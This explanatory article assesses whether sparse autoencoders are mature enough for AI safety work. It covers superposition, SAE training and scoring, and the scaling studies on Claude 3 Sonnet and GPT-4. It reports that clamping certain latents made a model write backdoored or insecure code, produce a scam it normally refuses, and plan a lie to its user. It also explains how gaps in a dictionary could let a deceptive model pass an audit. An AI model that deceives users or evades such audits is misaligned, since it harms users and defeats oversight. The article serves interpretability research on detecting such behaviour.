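# Are sparse autoencoders mature enough for AI safety research?

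## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would make it mature enough for safety work?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active units, and people can often say what a unit stands for, such as legal terms or words that begin with "w". The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Since 2023, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as many academics and independent researchers, have trained SAEs on language models.

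Developers judge a model mainly by what it writes, but a model may write acceptable answers during testing for reasons that would produce bad ones elsewhere. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model acts as its developers wish during training while pursuing some other aim. A list of the concepts active inside the model would be a separate source of evidence. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs supply a list good enough to act on, and much of the disagreement is about how training produces the list and how it is then used.

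### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Pythia-70M, a small open model that researchers often use for experiments, has activations of 512 numbers, and larger models have longer ones.

In some parts of the network, each number in an activation is the output of one neuron. In language models, knowing what each neuron responds to is usually not enough to interpret the activation, because a single neuron can respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The Anthropic study *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and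 Korean text, so an observer who sees it fire cannot tell which of these is present.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues explored in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this hypothesis, a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. The activation on a token is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is active. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A model that uses these can store more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

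Two dimensions are enough to show both the trick and its price. Take three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three feature directions, which measure how much of each feature it contains, are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference. A network can remove them with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets every negative number to zero. When the first two features are both present with strength 1, the dot product with each of their directions is 0.5, half the true value. When all three are present with strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so nothing later in the network could distinguish three features from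 none.

Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in networks they trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks stored only the two most important. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store the others too.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because they can arise without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a network with a single neuron, which is either on or off, sees four kinds of input equally often, and each calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one kind of input and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires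 for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The assumption that features are directions also has exceptions, and the survey by Barez and colleagues lists several cases in which a model's representation of a concept is not linear.

### Probes and steering

When a concept has a direction, researchers can use it without an autoencoder through two simple tools, linear probes and steering. To build a linear probe, they collect activations from texts with and without the concept, label them, and train a classifier that computes *w·x + b* for an activation *x* and classifies the concept as present when the result is above zero. To steer a model, they add or subtract a multiple of the direction *d* while the model runs, replacing *x* with *x + αd*, which changes the model's behaviour. For instance, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests.

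Both tools require someone to name the concept beforehand, and a probe also requires labelled examples of it. An SAE requires neither, and the main reason to use one is that it may find a concept nobody thought to look for.

### Encoder, sparse code, decoder

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation *x* of *n* numbers into a longer vector *f(x)* of *m* numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns this sparse code back into an approximation of the activation, written *x̂*:

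$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the *m* units is a latent. It has a strength on each token, *fᵢ(x)*, and a direction *dᵢ*, which is one column of the decoder matrix. The full set of latents and directions is the dictionary. Written out, the decoder computes

$$\hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

which has the same form as the sum that makes up an activation under superposition. The hope is that training will make the latents line up with the model's own features. Many authors, Bricken and colleagues among them, call the latents "features" from the start, and that usage hides the possibility that the two differ. Their own SAEs read a layer of 512 neurons and had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they trained them on 8 billion activations.

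Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. In the classic form, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used on the Pythia models, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, *x − x̂*. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by a weight *λ* that the researcher chooses.

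The three directions above show why the loss needs a penalty. If an SAE has exactly those directions and the activation is (2, 0), strengths of (2, 0, 0) reconstruct it perfectly, but so do (3, 1, 1) and (10, 8, 8), because equal amounts of all three directions cancel. All three codes have zero reconstruction error, but with *λ* = 0.4 their penalties are 0.80, 2.00 and 10.40, so the loss is lowest for the code that uses a single latent.

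Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but this count changes in jumps and is flat in between, so it gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. One substitute is the sum of the latents' strengths. However, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

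The substitute also biases the reported strengths. Exact reconstruction of (2, 0) gives a loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. If the encoder reports a strength of 1.8 instead of 2, the squared error rises to 0.04 and the penalty falls to 0.72, for a total of 0.76. This is the lowest possible loss, because (2 − *a*)² + 0.4*a*, where *a* is the reported strength, reaches its minimum at *a* = 1.8. For a feature of true strength *g* that is present alone, the loss is lowest when the encoder reports *g* − *λ*/2, and a feature weaker than *λ*/2 is reported as zero. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this constant deduction in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and called it a significant problem in the SAEs of the time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) saw its effect in trained SAEs in an OpenAI study, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They held fixed which latents were active on each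 token and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with the L1 penalty, these strengths tended to be higher than the ones the encoder had reported.

None of this guarantees that the latents are the model's features. Early optimism came from tests on artificial data. In its interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), the AI safety company Conjecture generated vectors from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions. A simple SAE recovered those directions for penalty weights within a range of almost a factor of ten. Below that range, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well even though its latents pointed in the wrong directions. Researchers can't run the same check on a real language model because they don't know its true directions.

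### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Later designs replace the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE (Gao and colleagues) keeps the *k* largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. In the earlier example, with *k* = 1, the latent stays at 2 and the loss is zero, so nothing pushes the strength down. A fixed *k* gives every token the same number of latents, however much or little it contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore keeps the *B × k* largest values across a batch of *B* tokens, so one token may get a single latent while another gets more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. JumpReLU SAEs, introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learn a separate threshold for each latent, set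 values below it to zero and leave values above it unchanged. Their loss penalises the number of active latents. This count provides no slope to train on, so training estimates one from values close to a threshold. With a penalty of 0.4 per active latent, a value of 2 in the same example gives a loss of 0.40 and a value of 1.8 gives 0.44, so training favours the correct strength. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), use an existing sparsity rule, usually BatchTopK, but change what the SAE must reconstruct. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size. This favours general latents, such as one for punctuation, early in the list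 and leaves narrower ones, such as one for commas, for later.

### The usual scores

Two numbers accompany almost every SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here *x̄* is the mean activation, so an SAE that always output the mean would score zero. If the three features in the example occur equally often, one at a time and with strength 2, the SAE that estimates this strength as 1.8 has an L0 of 1 and an explained variance of 99 per cent.

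Neither number measures whether a person can understand the latents, and dictionaries are too large for people to read through. Automated interpretation uses a language model instead. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues adopted from OpenAI, a language model is given passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. It then uses only that description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The description "legal terms and court case references" sounds reasonable but scored only 0.19.

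A description can also score highly and still be misleading. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The broader description "stop" earns a high score even though it covers many cases where the latent doesn't fire, because the scoring depends more on covering the real activations than on avoiding false ones. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries get larger and latents more specific.

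### Four uses and the evidence each would need

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, so the method can at least run at scale. Whether it is mature enough depends on the job. Bricken and colleagues described some of these jobs in 2023, when they wrote that a good decomposition would let people monitor a model for a given feature and change its behaviour predictably. SAEs have four uses in safety work, and some need much stronger evidence than others.

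The least demanding use of a sparse autoencoder is to suggest problems for someone to investigate. An auditor looks through the latents that fire while a model handles a task, notices one whose description mentions concealment, and investigates by trying new prompts, searching the training data, and reading the transcripts more closely. Because this investigation has to establish whether the problem is real, the autoencoder can miss most of the model's features and describe others badly, yet still be useful if enough leads turn out to be real. Judging this use requires evidence of how many leads survive an independent check, how many hours are wasted on false ones, and whether the auditor finds anything that a method requiring less work, such as reading the transcripts, would have missed.

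Detecting a known problem is harder, because it matters when a latent fails to fire. A company that wants an alarm whenever a user seeks help with a weapon needs to know how often the latent misses dangerous conversations and how often it flags harmless ones, measured on data that wasn't used to choose the latent. When the problem is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one conversation in ten thousand is dangerous, and a latent fires on 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the others. In a million conversations it raises roughly 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are genuine. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because a researcher who inspects only the texts on which a latent fires will never see one. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents could identify the first letter of each token, a task where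 the right answer is always known, and found some that seemed reliable but failed to fire on tokens where they should have.

In detection, SAEs also compete with linear probes. Anyone who can name the problem can usually collect examples of it and train a probe on them, so the SAE has to match the probe or offer something the probe lacks. Barez and colleagues already recommend probes and other supervised methods as the more direct tools once the concept is settled.

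To change a model's behaviour, a researcher needs evidence about causes. A latent may track a concept faithfully while the model makes no use of that direction, and then editing it achieves nothing. Barez and colleagues propose three tests. Removing the latent should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity); activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour (sufficiency); and the effect should be confined to that concept (specificity). Cunningham and colleagues show what a careful edit looks like:

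$$x'=x+\sum_{i\in F}(\bar{f}_i-f_i)\,d_i$$

The edit changes the strength *fᵢ* of each latent in a chosen set *F* to a desired value and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For safety work, the tests must cover unusual inputs and the model's general competence, and must compare the edit with ordinary steering, prompting and further training. The dictionary does not have to be complete, because one effective direction is enough even if the model has other ways to represent the same concept.

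A single instance is enough to show that a model represents a plan to deceive its user, but ruling out such a plan is a claim about everything in the model. To rule it out with an SAE, an auditor has to know that the dictionary contains a latent for every form the plan could take, that each of these latents fires whenever its feature is present, that its description is right, and that the reconstruction error contains nothing relevant. The auditor also has to have examined the right layers on the right inputs. If any of these conditions fails, a dangerous model and a safe one can produce the same results.

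In the three-direction example, suppose the SAE has learned *d₁* and *d₂* but has no latent for *d₃*, and the third feature appears with strength 2. Its dot product with each of the known directions is −1, so after the ReLU both latents output zero, even though the missing feature is at full strength. This error barely affects the usual scores. If the third feature occurs on one token in a thousand, the other two share the remaining tokens equally, and the SAE reconstructs those tokens perfectly, explained variance is still about 99.9 per cent. Safety auditors worry most about rare features like this one that nobody has listed.

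More latents might fill that gap, but finding one representation of a concept does not exclude others. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that controls refusal need not capture everything in the model that represents it. Bricken and colleagues asked that a decomposition explain "a significant portion" of what a layer does, which is a sensible standard for science but too weak for ruling something out. That would require a measured rate of misses, for example from tests in which one team plants a problem in a model and another team uses the SAE to search for it without knowing what it is. It would also require some limit on what the unreconstructed part of the activation can contain, and a reason to think that the planted problems resemble those that arise naturally in training.

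## Why did some researchers conclude that the method was ready?

The argument that SAEs are ready for safety work has five premises: researchers can train SAEs on frontier models, the most capable of their day; people can say what most latents stand for; changing a latent changes the model's behaviour in the expected way; some latents concern deception, bias or dangerous code; and anyone can download trained SAEs for free. Several groups gave evidence for these premises between 2023 and 2025. Most claimed less than the argument requires, and some warned readers not to conclude that SAEs were ready.

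### A model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues chose a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which was about the simplest one that nobody could yet explain. In a model this shallow, a latent's effect on the next token is roughly proportional to how strongly the latent activates, so they could calculate the effect from the weights. They looked most closely at one dictionary of 4,096 latents.

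One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98 per cent of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responds to Arabic in this way. Among the 20 texts that most strongly activated each neuron, the researchers found only one Arabic example in total. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it at its maximum after the numbers 1 to 10 made the model continue in Arabic script. The SAE learned from activations alone, with no information about their effect on the output, so its training could not have optimised for this match between what activates the latent and how the latent affects the output.

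The researchers had picked this example because a computer can easily recognise Arabic script. To learn about typical latents, one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each, he tried to form a hypothesis about its meaning, then rated his confidence in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the tokens that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made more likely. The maximum score was 14. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when a rater sees only the examples that activate it most strongly. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that he could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron.

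That is a very large gap, though it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and from 162 latents and neurons. The researchers had set aside 460 of the 4,096 latents because these never fired, or fired on fewer than one text in a million and behaved oddly. Latents had a smaller advantage in a test without a human rater. Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each unit to predict whether the unit would make a given token more likely. Its predictions were right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

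Two further checks suggested that the latents reflected something the model had learned. The researchers shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They also trained a second language model from a different random start. The median correlation between a latent from the first model and its closest match from the second was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

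Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment by Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, and his comment was published with their study. He wrote that the core results seemed to hold and that a significant fraction of his latents were interpretable. But more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand, and almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder weights. He could not work out what they were detecting.

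### "Engineering rather than science"

When Anthropic announced the study in October 2023, it wrote that it felt "for the first time" that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". This was a judgement about the state of the field, and it concerned interpreting models rather than certifying them as safe. It still supported the case for readiness, because if the scientific problem was largely solved, most of the remaining work was training larger SAEs.

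Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE for a layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 latents per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters, and they thought training it might cost more than training the original model. They were still optimistic, because AI companies have a great deal of experience with expensive training runs. But in the same study they wrote that they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent, because they had no systematic way to tell whether the latents they extracted were good. A larger SAE does not solve that problem, and it gives researchers more latents to check.

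### Scaling up in 2024

The main support for the first premise appeared within a few weeks in 2024. In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three took their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, at the midpoint of the network, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts.

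The researchers first trained many smaller SAEs and measured how the loss fell as they used more computation. The loss followed a power law, a regular curve that they could extend to plan the largest run. This made scaling somewhat predictable, but it was wasteful. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working ones.

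Gao and colleagues published their GPT-4 dictionary in June. They had trained its 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, and only 7 per cent were dead. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from starting each latent with matching directions in the encoder and decoder, and from adding a term to the loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. They too found regular scaling laws. With the number of active latents fixed, however, a larger language model needed a larger SAE to reach the same reconstruction error, which was less encouraging for anyone planning to study future systems.

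By mid-2024, two companies had shown that SAEs can be trained on commercial models and yield latents that people can study. Each company had covered one layer of one model, and the reconstructions still lost part of each activation. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet; even their largest dictionary had no latent for many London boroughs that the model could name. They estimated that finding all the features in all the layers with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

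They also divided the limitations of their work into superficial ones and "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address". The fundamental challenges included the lack of any true answer against which to judge a dictionary and the likelihood that models spread some features across several layers. Several of the same people had worked on the 2023 study, yet this list of scientific problems is hard to reconcile with the announcement that Anthropic had made less than eight months before.

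### How many latents can people name?

No one did scoring like Jermyn's on the largest latent dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, write descriptions of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and then predict their activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. They also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. So the latents were clearly easier to interpret than neurons, but that is a low standard, since the median neuron scored 0 in Jermyn's test.

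The researchers selected the latents that became famous differently, choosing ones with straightforward interpretations. The best known fires on the Golden Gate Bridge's name in several languages and on photographs of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When it fires weakly, the text may be about other bridges or San Francisco landmarks. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the latent's description fit about a thousand passages that activated it, and gave high ratings to those that activated it strongly.

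This test shows whether the concept is present when the latent fires. The researchers wrote that the reverse, whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present, was harder to measure. They checked that the bridge latent fired on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in various languages, and left further measurement to future work.

OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 were weaker. Its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), described the 16 million latents as "oft-interpretable" and as patterns "that we hope are human interpretable". In the technical paper, Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of the random examples on which a latent fired were "not yet adequately monosemantic", especially in GPT-4. They believed that better techniques and greater scale might fix this. The premise that people can name most latents was therefore still partly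 a forecast for frontier models in 2024.

### Changing the model by changing a latent

Templeton and colleagues produced the most memorable evidence for SAEs by clamping latents, which means fixing a latent's strength at a chosen value on every token. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

A latent for errors in code fired on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in a Python program and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to a high value on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output that a working version would have produced. The texts on which the latent fires suggest its meaning,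 but the two interventions show that the model uses the latent when it predicts what code will do.

The researchers also removed latents one at a time to see which contributed to an answer. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents that mattered most to the answer, Sacramento, represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps in the reasoning. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active across the prompt and the California latent the 97th, so an auditor who looked only at the most active latents would have missed both.

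Templeton and colleagues compared certain latents with simple directions made from the same few examples they had used to find those latents. They made each direction by subtracting the model's activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended, even where the corresponding latent succeeded. This was early evidence that SAEs offered something simpler tools lacked. The researchers limited the claim to cases with very few examples and said they had not rigorously compared their latents with other steering methods.

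The demonstrations are also limited as evidence for practical control because interesting results usually required clamping a latent outside the range it reached on real text. An effect at ten times the normal maximum shows that a direction can influence the model, but it is weak evidence of how much the direction does so in ordinary use.

### Latents for deception, bias and dangerous code

For safety researchers, the most striking part of the Claude 3 Sonnet study was a set of latents with alarming descriptions. They concerned software security flaws and backdoors, scam emails, biological weapons, hateful language, flattery, secrecy, treacherous turns, and hiding one's strength while waiting for the right moment.

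Clamping many of these latents changed the model's behaviour. When the latent for unsafe code was set to five times its maximum observed value, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. Clamping the backdoor latent made it write a program that opened a hidden connection, and the scam-email latent made it write a scam that it was trained to refuse and normally would. When a latent for hatred and slurs was clamped to twenty times its maximum, the model alternated between racist text and passages condemning itself for writing it. When the secrecy latent was raised, the model used a scratchpad, where it reasoned before answering, to plan a lie to the user.

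Templeton and colleagues argued against treating the last result as evidence of hidden intentions. They wrote that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The texts that most strongly activated the latent for hiding strength were about people, such as a character who had spent years waiting for revenge. A model trained on many stories needs some way to represent such a plot. When the researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, latents for destructive AI and for consciousness became active, but the researchers cautioned that this implied neither malicious goals nor consciousness. The latent for destructive AI might become active while a model explains that its developers trained it to be harmless.

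The researchers found these latents mostly by writing prompts about a topic they had in mind and looking at what fired, because there were too many latents to inspect one by one. This is a good way to show that a dictionary contains a latent for deception, but it requires researchers to think of looking for deception in the first place.

One experiment came closer to an audit. The researchers told the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, which is impossible for a model of this kind while the word is still in its input. Among the latents active just before the answer, they found one for internal conflict and dilemmas. When they clamped it at twice its maximum, the model gave the word and wrote that it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also worked. The researchers had chosen the prompt because it reliably produced a false answer, so they knew the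 answer was false before they examined the latents. They also did not report how often the conflict latent fires when a model answers truthfully. They stated that "the present work does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

### Free dictionaries

Few outsiders could check the results on commercial models. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Sonnet private and did not disclose its size. Gao and colleagues released their code and SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old open model, but for GPT-4 they released only a tool for viewing the latents. Nanda had already published two SAEs for his one-layer model and a tutorial.

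Google DeepMind went much further in 2024 with Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. It covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions, so a student could compare layers or test a claim about steering without paying to train an SAE. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. It added transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, and so describe what the layer computes.

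These releases made the method much easier to adopt and also easier to criticise, since sceptics could now test the same dictionaries as enthusiasts. A freely available dictionary can still have latents that often miss what their labels describe, and an error in a popular dictionary will affect everyone who relies on it.

### Confidence from companies

Later statements of confidence have often come from companies with something to gain. Eric Ho of Goodfire, a start-up whose business is interpretability, wrote *On Optimism for Interpretability* after an April 2025 update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. He cited SAEs as evidence that models encode many concepts people can understand, and argued that the method would improve with more computation because it needs no labelled examples. He added that researchers can repeat an experiment on a model as often as they like, which biologists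 cannot do with a living thing. On safety, he predicted that sufficient progress "will enable us" to test models for scheming and flattery. Ho acknowledged that interpretability "is not a solved science" and still needed breakthroughs.

Anthropic, which sells the models it studies, has described its interpretability research in both bold and cautious terms. In *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that the company's researchers claimed a "fundamental breakthrough" in understanding how language models form their answers. In an undated information sheet for general readers, Anthropic wrote that dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, lets researchers work out what a model is "thinking" only "to some limited degree", and that it "might" help make models safer.

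Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for much more investment in interpretability research in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He warned that researchers have to work quickly if interpretability is to "mature in time to matter", and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, quoted the warning approvingly on its blog. Amodei was among the method's most prominent supporters, and he wrote about interpretability as a field that had yet to mature.

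## How much of a model's activity does the reconstruction lose?

An SAE's latents describe its reconstruction of an activation, and that reconstruction is always incomplete. Templeton and colleagues reported that each of their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on a token. Up to 35 per cent of the variance may have been lost. Researchers measure the loss either by the size of the error or by how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. An SAE can do very well on one measure and rather poorly on the other.

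### The size of the error

Explained variance compares squared lengths, which makes errors look small. At 80 per cent explained variance, the average squared error is 0.2 times the average squared length of the centred activation, *x* − *x̄*. Taking the square root, a typical error is about 45 per cent as long as the centred activation. At 65 per cent explained variance it is about 59 per cent as long, and even at 99 per cent it is a tenth as long.

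How much the reconstruction error matters depends on what it contains. Suppose a centred activation is the sum of 100 equally strong features at right angles to one another, each accounting for 1 per cent of the squared length. An SAE that captures 80 of them perfectly and misses the other 20 has an explained variance of 80 per cent. An SAE that recovers all 100 at 55 per cent of their true strength gets almost the same score, because the squared error on each feature is 0.45², or about 0.2 of the feature's squared length. An auditor looking for one dangerous feature would much prefer the second SAE, because the first has a one-in-five chance of missing it.

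Newer designs are less prone to underestimating feature strengths. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions by Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs were still about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. But a uniform 10 per cent shortfall accounts for an error equal to only 1 per cent of the squared length, so it can't explain most of an error as large as those above.

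### Running a model on its reconstruction

To measure the harm an error does, researchers run the model up to the layer that the SAE reads, replace the activation *x* with the reconstruction *x̂*, and let the remaining layers finish. They then compare the model's predictions with its normal ones. One measure is the rise in cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the normal probabilities *P* and the altered ones *Q*:

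$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t}P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence can measure changes in a model's predictions that don't affect the loss. Suppose a model normally gives probability 0.4 to the token that actually comes next, 0.5 to a second token and 0.1 to a third. If the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities, the most likely token changes and the KL divergence is 0.64, but the loss stays the same.

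Many studies turn the loss into a percentage by comparing it with the loss when the activation is set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with the residual stream set to zero, and rises to only 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE recovers 98 per cent of the difference between 2 and 12. But a rise from 2 to 2.2 can be a serious setback for a language model, because small reductions in loss require large increases in training.

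Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss, but they considered this score misleading and instead asked how much training would produce a model with the same loss. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent as much pretraining compute. The comparison uses average loss, so GPT-4 may have kept most of its abilities and become much worse at a few, rather than becoming evenly weaker.

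### Are these errors worse than random ones?

If an SAE's errors were just noise, random errors of the same length should do about as much damage. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on GPT-2 small, using SAEs for its residual stream and 2 million tokens of text. He replaced each activation, one layer at a time, with its reconstruction, and then with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

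Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. Correcting the length of the reconstructions did not close it for the residual stream, so underestimated feature strengths were not the cause. The damage also did not depend on errors accumulating over many tokens, since replacing the activation on a single token still caused more than twice as much divergence as random noise. Many reconstructions did no more damage than a random error, but others did far more.

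Random noise may have been too easy a comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random vector points mostly in directions where they hardly vary, and changes in those directions may have little effect on the model. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and confirmed Gurnee's result for random noise. They then tested errors along the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. These did roughly as much damage as the SAE's errors, though the match varied between layers.

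This removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful. It gives little reassurance about what the errors contain, because a model uses the differences between real activations to tell one text from another. An error that does as much damage as a step along one of these differences disturbs something that affects the model's predictions.

Researchers can also train an SAE to preserve the model's predictions. These end-to-end SAEs usually have a large reconstruction error but a low KL divergence. Lee and Heimersheim found that the latents of end-to-end SAEs did not influence GPT-2's output more than those of ordinary SAEs, contrary to what they expected.

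### What remains as dictionaries grow

More latents do reduce the error, but perhaps only down to a floor. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs for the share of variance left unexplained by *n* latents, of which *k* are active on each token:

$$L(n,k)=e^{\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{\zeta+\eta\ln k}$$

With their fitted values, the first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on *n*. Since *ζ* is −1.32 and *η* is −0.085, the second term equals about 0.18 when *k* is 128, so an SAE with 128 active latents would never explain more than about 82 per cent of the variance, however many latents it had. Allowing 512 active latents lowers this floor only to about 0.16. These figures extrapolate a curve that holds only while *k* is small compared with the length of the activation. Gao and colleagues had not been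 sure that there should be a floor, and suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise or structure that SAEs capture badly.

The loss may also have less discouraging explanations. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* considers whether researchers train SAEs badly or allow too few latents to be active, as well as whether the method's basic assumptions are wrong. Better training would fix the first problem but not mistaken assumptions.

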